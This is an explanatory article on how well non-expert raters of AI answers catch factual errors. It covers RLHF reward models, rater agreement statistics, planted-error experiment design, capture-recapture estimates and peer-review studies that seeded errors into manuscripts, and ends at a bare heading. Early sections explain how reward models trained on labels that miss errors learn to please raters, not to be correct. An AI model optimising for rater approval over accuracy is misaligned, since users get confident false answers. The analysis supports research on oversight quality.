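# Can non-expert raters detect the errors they are asked to penalize?

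## What raters are asked to do and what happens when they miss an error

Companies that build AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude pay people, called raters, to judge the systems' answers. A rater may score an answer, choose between two answers, or mark a false claim, and the recorded judgment is called a label. Developers use labels to train new models and to test and rank finished ones.

The instructions for raters usually include a rule to penalize false statements. Raters can only penalize the false statements they notice, and their labels alone do not show how many they missed. Measuring that requires knowing where the errors are, so the best measurements come from experiments in which researchers plant errors in a text and count how many of them readers report. Most of those experiments used peer reviewers for scientific journals, and how well the results apply to people who rate AI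 output depends on how similar the two jobs are.

### From a label to a trained model

The standard way to train on labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes three steps. First, people write example answers, and the developers train a language model to imitate them. Next, raters rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developers use the rankings to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to answers that raters would probably prefer for a given prompt. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores.

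Suppose a user asks who performed the first human heart transplant and what became of the patient. Answer A is five fluent sentences, which include the claims that Christiaan Barnard operated in Cape Town in December 1968 and that the patient, Louis Washkansky, lived another eighteen days. Answer B gives the surgeon, the patient and the eighteen days in one flat sentence, with no date. The only error in either answer is the year, which should be 1967. A rater who misses it will probably prefer A.

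Training then pushes the reward model's score for A, r(A), above its score for B, r(B). The quantity that training reduces is

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability that a rater prefers A. If the two scores start out equal, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With A two points ahead, the probability is 0.88 and the loss 0.13. So training widens the gap, wrong year and all. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and OpenAI split each ranking into all its possible pairs, which means that an answer with an unnoticed error in a ranking of nine went into eight comparisons.

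The label "A is better" looks the same whether the rater missed the error in the year or saw it and thought it trivial. How much such labels distort a reward model depends on how common they are and whether they are biased in the same direction. Such labels do get into real training data. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model to write critiques listing the problems in a text, and it identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless". Mistakes in test data can last even longer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in original preference labels had carried over into later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants, because people had treated the first label as settled.

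### Noticing, being sure, marking down

The wrong year counts against answer A only if the rater notices that something may be off, becomes sure enough that it is an error, and lowers the score for it. A search engine can help the rater become sure but does very little to help them notice the problem, so it matters which of these steps failed.

Even experts miss errors. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled each example independently and then discussed their disagreements. Of the labels they changed during discussion, 69.3% went from "no contradiction" to "contradiction" because one expert had missed the contradiction the first time.

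Raters need a source and enough time to confirm an error. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published the instructions given to raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a set of about 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Raters could use a search engine to check claims against freely available pages, but could not use AI tools. Google required less checking from the raters of Bard, its chatbot before Gemini. According to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, Google told them to grade answers based on current knowledge or a quick web search, and added: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Some raters had as little as three minutes per task. A rater who vaguely doubts a date such as 1968 may well let it go in that time. More time does not always help, since, as *Truthful AI* (2021) points out, a rater may label a false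 statement true or uncertain because it is complex and difficult to evaluate.

Whether a known error lowers an answer's score depends partly on the instructions. Wang and colleagues had raters tick a box for "Contains incorrect information" and score correctness from 1 to 5, but told them to consider overall helpfulness first and correctness second when deciding which answer to prefer. Their example asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names England. Raters were to prefer the first, because the user asked about the winner. This is sensible, but it means a conscientious rater could spot the error in the transplant year, tick the box and still choose A.

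For InstructGPT, OpenAI first asked raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they labelled training data, then to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in the final tests. Even then, raters could prefer a much more helpful answer to a slightly more truthful one, except in high-stakes subjects such as medicine or law. Other developers let raters decide how to weigh the criteria. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen annotators chose the better of two long research reports with no fixed weights, because the researchers wanted to capture how people balance the criteria.

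A bare preference is therefore a poor measure of what raters notice. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers mark each type of error as present or absent, and a different group give overall scores from 1 to 5. Factual errors had little effect on the overall scores. Asking for error marks separately, as they did, is a better way to find out what a group of raters detects.

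### Detection rate, false alarm rate and prevalence

A rater might have to say whether each of 100 answers contains an error, when 20 of them contain one error each.

| | Answer has an error | Answer is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater marks an error | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Rater marks no error | 8 | 76 | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

- **Prevalence** is the share of answers that contain an error before anyone checks them: 20 of 100, or 20%.
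- **Detection rate** is the share of the errors present that the rater reports: 12 of 20, or 60%.
- **False alarm rate** is the share of correct answers that the rater wrongly reports as faulty: 4 of 80, or 5%.

The rater judges 88 out of 100 answers correctly, only 8 more than a rater who never marked any answer would. The detection rate can also mislead on its own, because a rater who marked all 100 answers would detect every error.

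Filling in this table requires knowing in advance whether each answer is correct. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) did this on a small scale, giving one annotator 30 images whose labels were already known to be right or wrong. The annotator reached a decision on 29, accepted 4 of the 14 wrong labels as correct (29%), and called no correct label wrong. In the table's terms, the detection rate was 71% and the false alarm rate was zero. The detection rate is based on one person's decisions about only 14 wrong labels, so a second annotator could easily have a different rate.

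### Why two raters can agree and both be wrong

Agreement is the share of items on which raters give the same label. It is easy to measure because it doesn't require knowing the correct labels, which is probably why so many papers report it instead of a detection rate. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

Two raters can agree more often without either one catching more errors. A second rater could have the same 60% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate as the one in the table. If the two made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 83 of the 100 answers and both be wrong on about three of those. If they made exactly the same mistakes, they would agree on all 100 answers and both be wrong on 12, though each would still have the same detection rate.

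Shared mistakes are just what one should expect when neither rater knows the subject and both read the same confident sentence about December 1968.

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the majority vote of three AI judges matched that of human experts 69.2% of the time, but kappa was 0.30. For the two independent raters above, chance alone would produce 73% agreement, and kappa is 0.36. The two raters with identical mistakes have a kappa of 1, the highest possible value, and still miss eight errors.

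High agreement can also come from discarding labels that disagree. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped comparisons where even those three were far apart. They report a kappa of 0.89 and attribute part of it to the filtering. If four people rate the transplant answers and only one notices the error in the year, the filter removes that person's label as an outlier.

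A stricter version of the same idea works better but still misses some errors. OpenAI included a question in SimpleQA, a test made of short factual questions, only if two trainers independently found the same answer (*Introducing SimpleQA*, 2024). After a third trainer answered a sample of 1,000 questions, OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions in the test were faulty. Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google later reviewed the test for *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). They removed duplicates and balanced the topics, which left 1,218 questions, then dropped 145 of those (about 12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. The two percentages are not comparable because the Google team had deliberately favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and such questions are more likely to be faulty.

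Testing a model with the same raters who trained it has the same problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the early papers on the method, called this "perilous" because a good result shows that the model has learned to please those raters, but not whether they were judging the right thing.

### Who the raters are, and how their work compares with a reviewer's

A non-expert is a rater without working knowledge of the text's subject, whatever their education. A rater with a master's in economics is still a non-expert on the history of heart surgery. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey, 17 had a bachelor's or master's degree. OpenAI picked its team of about 40 contractors largely for how they handled sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. None of its four selection criteria measured how many factual errors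 a candidate caught.

Later projects are much bigger. Wang and colleagues drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. They required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code, but set a lower bar for the general questions that made up nearly half the set. The Nation (2025) reported an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers through its contractors. Working conditions can be poor. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, the median wage was $15 an hour, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of those with an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, so it may have reached dissatisfied workers more readily than others.

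A journal reviewer's task is similar to a rater's. Both read fluent text written by someone else, without an answer key and without knowing whether it contains errors, and both judge the text as a whole, with errors as one consideration among several. But journals choose reviewers for their knowledge of the field, usually don't pay them, and give them weeks to return a report, on which they may spend several hours. The manuscript runs to thousands of words and often includes statistics, while an answer in the NVIDIA set averages about 1,700 characters, or a little under 300 words.

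Reviewers have more expertise and time than raters, but raters have far less text to search and can often look up a fact, whereas a reviewer cannot look up whether a paper's measurements are correct. Raters also tend to see two answers side by side, and a contradiction between them hints at an error. If answer B had mentioned December 1967, the year in answer A would have been much harder to overlook. The detection rate for reviewers therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate for raters.

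Not all raters are as pressed for time as those who graded Bard in three minutes. The OpenAI contractors whom McAleese and colleagues asked to review code had a median of five years' experience with Python. They took around fifty minutes per item and could run the code and consult manuals.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

AI developers still use crowd workers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June, mentions workers from data platforms who help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. There is now also a market for experts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms that place lawyers, doctors and engineers with AI labs to teach and grade models. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) found a more mixed group in this better-paid tier, including professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers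 and recent graduates with advanced degrees, so a rater hired as an expert may not be an expert in the subject of a given answer.

The form of the label has also changed. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics, which list the criteria an answer should meet, have joined preferences as one of the two dominant kinds of feedback where no automatic check of the answer exists. A rubric narrows the rater's question from "which answer is better?" to "does this answer meet this criterion?" For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), researchers gave several annotation teams a pilot task of this kind and hired the most accurate team in each domain. Accuracy is a better basis for hiring than agreement alone.

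AI judges do much of the grading, mainly because they are cheap. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research reports, one model graded 2,304 reports for $629, about 27 cents each, while ten PhD-level annotators checked a sample drawn from 12 reports. The annotators judged only what the report contained, without filling gaps from their own knowledge. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), annotators with legal training wrote the rubrics, a model scored the open-ended answers, and a person verified each pair. The set kept only pairs on which the person agreed with the automatic preference, so an error that both missed would stay in.

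Under these arrangements, a human mistake can affect the grading before it begins. If the person who writes the rubric for the transplant question does not think of the date, no criterion will cover it. OpenAI has an AI model grade SimpleQA by comparing each answer with the reference answer that its trainers agreed on. If that reference gave the year as 1968, the model would mark every correct answer wrong.

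## How to measure detection by planting errors

Each step of a planted-error experiment, from choosing the texts to scoring what readers report, involves a choice that can change the measured detection rate by many percentage points. Rates from two experiments are therefore comparable only if the researchers made similar choices.

### Choosing the texts and the errors

The texts should resemble the ones raters normally judge and contain as few errors of their own as possible. An unplanned error distracts from the planted one, and a rater who reports it appears to be raising a false alarm. For this reason, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well AI models find errors in scientific papers, used papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference. It also used recent papers, because the models were less likely to have seen them in training.

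Planting errors only in texts that were already correct can make the test easier. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people judge an AI model's written-out reasoning in six formats, and used only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that the model had solved correctly in all six. Such problems are probably simpler than average, and the errors planted in them may be simpler too. With AI answers, it is better to sample from the raters' ordinary work and have an expert correct any errors before planting new ones, because this keeps the hard topics in.

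Next comes a list of error types. For the question about the first heart transplant, part of it might look like this:

| | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date or figure | December 1968 instead of 1967 | The patient lived eighteen weeks instead of eighteen days | The operation took place in 1867 |
| Contradiction | Eighteen days in one sentence, nineteen in another | Cape Town in one sentence, Johannesburg in another | The patient died, then went home cured |
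| Omission | No cause of death | No mention of how long the patient lived | Nothing about what became of the patient |

An omission counts as an error only if there was a reason to include the missing material. Here, the reason is that the user asked what happened to the patient. If nobody had asked and the omission was not misleading, a rater who did not flag it would not have missed an error.

The severity levels need testing too. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in citations, numbers, mathematics and general matters such as consistency, each at the same three levels as in the table. Their "subtle" general errors included typos, which are easy to see, while the "clear" ones included mismatches between a paper's methods and its results. On machine-learning papers, AI reviewers caught 71% of the subtle general errors, 45% of the clear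 ones and 81% of the blatant ones.

Errors that are equally hard to notice can also differ in how much harm they do. A wrong year can be subtle and nearly harmless, while a missing warning about a drug interaction may be just as hard to notice and could kill someone. Difficulty and harm are both worth recording, as judged by people who do not take part in the test.

Researchers get their lists of error types from different places. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, drew up 62 categories, partly from existing checklists, and planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, took their types from a pilot study of real AI failures in research reports, such as invented references, reversed cause and effect, and dropped qualifiers. Xi and colleagues had a model extract a paper's central claims and then write an error that undermined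 one of them, without using a fixed list. That guarantees that the error matters, but a fixed list lets researchers report a separate detection rate for each type. For raters of AI answers, a list drawn from real AI failures seems best, since those are the errors they will meet.

### Planting the errors and checking them

Either people or an AI model can plant the errors. OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs into code by hand for McAleese and colleagues, while Zubeldia and colleagues paid only 87 cents in model fees to plant 177 errors in astrophysics papers. Most of the work is in checking the planted errors.

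Software can reject botched edits, but it cannot establish that the new sentence is false. Zubeldia and colleagues accepted an edit only if the passage to be replaced occurred exactly once, the text changed, no citation was added or removed, and the paper still compiled. When people examined 59 errors from each of the two models that Xi and colleagues used, they judged 90% of one model's errors and 97% of the other's to be valid. The rest mostly restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper. If one planted error in ten is not an error, a reader who catches every real error scores 90%, and a measured detection rate of 29% should be corrected to 32%.

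Huang and colleagues checked every planted error themselves, then asked the experts they had tested to confirm each one after the main work was finished. This step takes little effort and is worth copying, because a reader who has just missed an error has a motive to dispute it, which makes their confirmation more convincing.

The edited text should also be checked for a second error created by the edit. If someone changes the year of the transplant to 1968 but leaves a later sentence saying that Washkansky died just before Christmas 1967, a rater who knows nothing about heart surgery can catch the error by comparing the two sentences. That is fine if the aim was to plant a contradiction, but not if it was to test knowledge or fact-checking. Xi and colleagues let the model alter several passages for a single error to keep the paper coherent, then had it list every passage the error affected.

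### Clean copies, and how many errors to plant

Some readers should get the text without planted errors, because the false alarm rate can only be measured on correct material. No reader should see both versions of the same text, so the versions have to rotate among readers. Zubeldia and colleagues made one clean copy of each paper and three copies with planted errors. Litvak used no clean copies and could not say how many of the systems' other comments were wrong.

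Someone still has to check the complaints about clean copies, because a few will be right. Judging these complaints is harder than judging whether a review found a planted error. Zubeldia and colleagues used panels of AI judges for both tasks. The judges' verdicts correlated at 0.90 or more on whether a review had found a planted error, but only at 0.32 to 0.58 on whether a general complaint about a clean copy was justified.

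A published "false positive rate" may not be a false alarm rate, which is the share of correct items that a rater flags. Zubeldia and colleagues use the term for the share of a reviewer's complaints that are false. A rater who flags two of 100 answers, one of them wrongly, has a false positive rate of 50% by their definition and a false alarm rate of about 1%.

Planting many errors in one text saves money, but one error may affect whether readers catch the others. In a trial at the BMJ, a medical journal, some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the manuscript. Zubeldia and colleagues planted four errors in each copy and found no clear sign that a blatant error drew attention away from the others. AI reviewers caught 45% of errors when the worst of the other three was blatant and 50% when it was clear but not blatant, a difference within the margin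 of error. With no single-error copies to compare, they could not tell whether the presence of other errors affected detection. An AI answer of under 300 words can hold one planted error, perhaps two, and still look like something a current model would write.

### What to tell the readers

Readers who know they are in an experiment may behave differently, and the direction is hard to predict. In the BMJ trial *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) told reviewers that the manuscripts were part of a study. The researchers thought this could have reduced effort, because the exercise was artificial, or increased it, because the reviewers were being watched.

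Hidden test items avoid most of this. The researcher mixes items with known answers into ordinary work, so raters cannot save their effort for the test. Huang and colleagues did this with PhD-level specialists checking claims in AI-written reports. A quarter of all items were hidden tests. The researchers told the specialists that such tests existed and that full pay depended on passing them.

This is honest, and it measures what motivated people can do. A company that wants to know how good its existing labels are should still tell raters that some items are tests, but it should leave pay unchanged and keep errors about as common among the test items as in normal work. Four in five of Huang and colleagues' hidden claims were unsupported, so a specialist who rejected every claim would have been right 80% of the time.

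### Scoring the reports

Readers should describe errors in their own words, because a form with a box for "wrong date" prompts them to check the dates when they might not have otherwise. With free-text answers, researchers need to decide what counts as a detection before anyone reads the reports. A reasonable rule is that the reader must point to the right passage and say what is wrong with it. Under this rule, "I don't think it was 1968" counts, but "Some of the history may need checking" is too vague.

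Two people should apply the rule separately, without knowing who wrote a report or which group the reader was in, as two researchers did in the BMJ trial. Even trained scorers will sometimes disagree. In *FLAWS*, pairs of machine-learning researchers disagreed on 32 of 285 decisions about whether a model had found an error.

Readers can also raise their score by flagging everything. Xi and colleagues allowed each model at most ten passages and limited their length, because a model that returned the whole paper would have been credited with finding every error. Lim and colleagues had readers locate the error and then choose its type from five options, three of which were never correct. A reader with only a vague suspicion will often fail one of those steps.

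### How many raters and how many errors

Suppose 30 raters each read texts containing ten planted errors and report 29% of them, which is realistic for journal reviewers. That makes 300 judgments. If all of them are independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71 / 300) = 0.051,

or about ±5 percentage points.

They are unlikely to be independent, because a careful rater catches more of everything. If judgments by the same rater correlate at 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of

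1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9.

The margin of error grows by the square root of the design effect, to about ±7 points, and the 300 judgments carry only as much information as about 158 independent ones. Adding raters therefore improves precision more than giving each rater more errors. For the same 300 judgments, 60 raters with five errors each would give a margin of ±6 points, and ten raters with 30 errors each would give ±10.

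Zubeldia and colleagues found that an AI reviewer's detections within a paper were close to independent. But that reviewer is one system with one level of skill, and a group of raters will vary much more in skill.

These margins also apply only to the ten errors planted. An estimate of how well raters detect errors of this kind in general needs a wider margin, because another ten might be easier or harder to detect. If detection rates for individual errors vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and all 30 raters read the same ten, the margin is about ±14 points. Drawing each rater's ten from a pool of 60 reduces it to about ±8 without giving raters more to read. Preparing 60 good errors is more work than preparing ten, but it is usually the best use of the budget.

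### Estimating misses without planting

A method from ecology can give a rough estimate of how many errors are left in a real batch of answers, which a planted-error test does not show. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them, and count how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. According to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers have used the same idea since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after people inspect a program.

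Two raters who search the same texts separately can stand in for the two catches. Say rater A finds 12 errors, rater B finds 10, and 4 of these are the same. A found 4 of B's 10, which suggests that A catches about 40% of errors. If A's 12 errors are 40% of the total, there are 30. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, write this as

total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30.

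Together the raters found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different errors, so 12 remain unseen.

With numbers this small, the estimate is very uncertain. Webster and Kemp's more exact formula gives an average of about 16 unseen errors, with a standard deviation of about 14. Chapman's older correction for small samples gives about 10. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections of programs with 30 defects and found Chapman's version the best guide to whether a program needed a second inspection. More overlap makes the estimate much more certain. In a literature search that Webster and Kemp describe, two people found 177 and 265 relevant papers, with 171 in common, and the estimate was about four missed papers, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

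The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. When some are easier for everybody, the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 40 errors, 20 easy and 20 hard, and two raters who each have a 50% chance of catching any easy error and a 5% chance of catching any hard one. On average, each rater finds 11 errors. About 5 of these are found by both raters, and nearly all of those 5 are easy. The formula therefore gives a total of about 24 instead of 40. Both raters look thorough because they find the same easy errors, and they find too few hard ones to change the estimate much. Webster and Kemp therefore treat the result as a lower bound in such cases.

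Other problems push the estimate up. If A concentrates on figures and B on sources, they will overlap less than you would expect from their skill. False alarms have the same effect. If two of the errors that only A reported turn out to be correct statements, the estimated total drops from 30 to 25, so someone has to confirm every reported error before the total is calculated. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* found that estimates for naturally occurring defects in software requirements were too low after one inspection and too high after two. I would be wary of using the method to certify a batch as clean, but a small overlap between two raters is a good warning that many errors remain.

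### How the test can mislead

The biggest worry is that planted errors are easier or harder to catch than natural ones, partly because of choices the researchers make. Litvak's first set was so easy that AI models caught nearly everything, and making it harder took several rounds of revision, including deleting information from the papers. Xi and colleagues removed errors that their models rated too easy or could find again. This left 39% of the errors by one model and 7% of those by the other, so a detection rate on such a set measures how often raters catch hard errors.

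Planted errors can each look natural but still differ as a group from real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 84% of AI-written faulty programs for students' work. But about two thirds of the AI's bugs were faulty conditions or boundaries, while the students' mistakes were messier and more varied.

One check is to collect natural errors and see how many of them the planting method would have produced. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that, for multiplication, its method reproduced 95% to 99% of the models' own errors. Errors in prose are rarely identical, so one has to compare types instead. If raters catch 50% of wrong figures and 10% of omissions, a test with equal numbers of each would show a detection rate of 30%. But if 80% of natural errors are omissions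 and the rest are wrong figures, raters would catch only 18% of natural errors.

It also helps to include some confirmed natural errors and compare their detection rate with that of the planted ones. Confirmed errors will tend to be fairly easy to detect, since someone has already caught them.

Readers may recognise the source text. Some BMJ reviewers searched the literature and found that their manuscripts came from published articles. They then either assumed the work was good, or realised that someone had tampered with it and looked harder for errors. To see how much this matters, researchers can ask readers afterwards whether they recognised the text, then compare the results with and without those who did.

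An accidental inconsistency shows up in the raters' reports. If raters justify their objection to 1968 by pointing to another sentence in the answer, they have caught the contradiction and may know nothing about the date. Unusually high detection among people with no knowledge of the subject is another sign of an inconsistency.

Some errors are too easy or too hard to separate good raters from bad. The best and worst thirds of raters catch these errors at similar rates, when raters are ranked by their results on the other errors. An error that 29 of 30 raters caught is useless for deciding whom to hire. It should still count towards the group's detection rate, because dropping the easy errors would make the group look worse than it is.

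Lenient scoring is harder to spot from the results alone. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, a team member rescored 132 of the AI panel's decisions without seeing its verdicts. The two disagreed on only five, but in all five the panel had given credit and the person had not, so the detection rate was 34.8% by the panel's scoring and 31.1% by the person's. Researchers can test for leniency by mixing in reports on clean copies and having the scorers look for the planted errors as usual. Any "detection" in those reports is credit for a vague comment, because the clean copies never contained the errors.

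## What journal reviewers caught in doctored manuscripts

Researchers have planted errors in manuscripts since at least 1977 to test peer review. In the main experiments, medical reviewers reported on average between a tenth and a third of the errors. The reviewers knew their field, and some had three weeks to read a single paper. But researchers can count only the errors that reviewers write down, so the reviewers may have noticed more than they reported.

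### Two experiments from the 1990s

In 1994 Baxt, Waeckerle, Berlin and Callaham, three of them editors of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, sent the journal's reviewers a manuscript describing a fictitious clinical trial. It reported that the drug propranolol, given intravenously, relieved migraine better than a placebo. The four, who published their experiment in 1998, had deliberately put 10 major and 13 minor errors in the manuscript. Boudreau (2026) lists some of them in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*. The invented researchers gave no criteria for who could take part. They flipped a coin at midnight to decide which treatment to use the next day, so everyone treated on the same day got the same treatment. They also used an unvalidated pain scale, misspelled drug names and cited a few papers that did not exist.

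The journal sent the manuscript to 262 reviewers, and 203 returned a review. Two months earlier, it had told its reviewers that it would soon evaluate their performance and had let them opt out. The 203 who responded missed an average of 68% of the major errors and 75% of the minor ones.

The invented results also did not support the conclusions. A reviewer who knew very little about migraine could see this by comparing two parts of the paper. Yet 68% of the reviewers did not realise it, according to Lippert, Callaham and Lo (2011), in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*. This is a share of reviewers, which happens to equal the share of major errors missed.

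Editors at the same journal grade every review from 1 to 5. Lippert and colleagues report a correlation of 0.53 between those grades and a reviewer's ability to find planted errors in a test manuscript, so the grades account for a little over a quarter of the variation in that ability. A supervisor's opinion helps somewhat in choosing people who catch errors, but is a poor substitute for testing them.

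In a 1998 trial at the BMJ, Godlee, Gale and Martyn tested whether reviewers find more errors when they do not know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. They took an accepted paper on cognitive impairment and death in older people and, with its authors' consent, added eight weaknesses, including inconsistent statistics and misinterpreted findings. Of 420 reviewers, 221 replied. They commented on about two of the eight weaknesses on average, and neither condition made a clear difference. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

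If every reviewer had a 25% chance of catching each of the eight weaknesses independently, only 0.75⁸, or 10%, would have found none, instead of 16%. Some reviewers were probably much weaker than others, or wrote much shorter reports.

One of the five groups in this trial did not know it was part of a study. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the other groups, which is mildly reassuring about experiments where readers know they are being tested. But each group had only a few dozen reviewers, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, as Boudreau points out.

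### The BMJ training trial

Schroter and colleagues ran a larger experiment at the BMJ to see whether training helps reviewers. Of the 1,256 people they considered, 609 agreed to take part. The researchers chose three published trials about ways of organising clinical work, such as keeping medical records, so that reviewers from any specialty could judge them. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and locations, and put nine major and five minor errors into each paper. Reviewers were unpaid, received the journal's usual guidance and had three weeks to review each paper.

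Everyone reviewed the first paper without training. One randomly chosen group then attended a day of teaching, another received a package to work through at home, and a control group got no training. The second paper followed two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after the second.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of 607 of the reviewers, reports that they found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in the three papers, or 29%, 30% and 33%. They found a smaller share of the minor errors. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) gives the averages as between 0.85 and 1.09 of the five, or 17% to 22%, and puts the number of reviewers for each paper at between 418 and 522.

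In all three papers, reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. Randomisation is biased when something other than chance influences which patients get which treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Errors about the study's context were among those reviewers missed most often. Reviewers probably caught biased randomisation more often because courses on judging trials teach people to check the randomisation first, and the paper itself describes it. Judging the context takes some knowledge of other research.

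Individual reviewers also differed a good deal. Houghton gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If every reviewer had had the same 28.7% chance of catching each error independently, it would have been

√(9 × 0.287 × 0.713) = 1.36.

Squaring the two figures shows that the variance was about 1.96 times what chance alone would produce. Putting this into the earlier formula for judgments by the same person,

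1 + (9 − 1) × correlation = 1.96,

gives a correlation of 0.12. The value of 0.1 used earlier to work out how many raters a test needs is therefore about right for BMJ reviewers, and perhaps slightly low, because some errors were easier than others.

Training helped at first. The average numbers of major errors found, out of nine, were:

| Group | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
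| Day of teaching | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, the self-taught group found one more error than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.37). On the third paper, the gap shrank to two thirds of an error and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores and multiple comparisons. The control group had improved more between the two papers than the trained reviewers, whose scores did not fall. The control group may have benefited from practice, or the third paper may have been easier for people without training.

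These gains are modest, given that the training covered the same kind of paper used in the test. The best average, 3.37, was only 37% of the major errors. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, similarly concluded from ten studies that training reviewers may slightly improve error detection.

Training had a more lasting effect on what reviewers recommended than on the errors they found. In the self-taught group, 92% recommended rejecting the second paper and 91% the third, compared with 76% and 74% of the control group. The papers were bad enough that rejection was correct. Training can therefore improve reviewers' recommendations more than their error detection, and a test that records only recommendations would overstate how much the training helped them find errors.

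### Positive results and famous authors

The number of errors reviewers report also depends on what the paper found. Emerson, Leopold and colleagues (2010) invented a trial of whether patients should keep taking antibiotics for 24 hours after joint replacement or spine surgery. They wrote two versions, one in which patients on one of the treatments did better and one in which there was no clear difference. The versions were otherwise identical and contained the same five planted errors, which were subtle enough to require careful reading, according to Science News' *Journal bias*.

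The researchers sent one of the two versions to each of 238 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals, and 210 replied. Reviewers reported an average of 0.41 of the five errors (8%) in the positive version and 0.85 (17%) in the no-difference version. They also scored the methods section higher in the positive version, 8.24 against 7.53, though its wording was identical in both.

The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to two versions containing the same errors, and the detection rate was twice as high for one version as for the other. A reviewer who wants to see a paper published may read it less critically, or may notice a small error and not mention it. The scores for the methods section suggest that less critical reading was at least part of the reason.

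An older experiment produced a similar pattern. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 behavioural scientists different versions of a paper with a contradiction planted in it. As Boudreau recounts, about 71% noticed the contradiction when the results went against the paper's hypothesis, but only 31% when they supported it. These percentages are very rough because the 67 completed reviews were spread over five versions, or about 13 per version. Reviewers also disagreed about the theory the paper tested, and some may have welcomed the negative results.

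The Danish editor Povl Riis told Science News about a related experiment from around 1990. Scandinavian reviewers read the same paper either in English or in their own language. They thought the English version was stronger and overlooked more of its planted errors. They may have missed more because they were reading in a second language, rather than because of the prestige of English.

Well-known authors' names had no such effect on detection in a later test. In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016), the surgeon Kanu Okike described sending an invented study of communication and safety in surgery to 119 reviewers. Famous authors' names were shown to 62 of them, and the other 57 saw no names. Seeing the names raised the share who recommended acceptance by 19 percentage points, but both groups found, on average,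 fewer than one of the five planted errors. With so few errors found, a difference in detection would have been hard to see.

For people who rate AI answers, the closest equivalent to a positive result is probably an answer that confirms what they already believe. A test for raters should therefore plant some of its errors in answers they will want to accept.

### Errors that nobody planted

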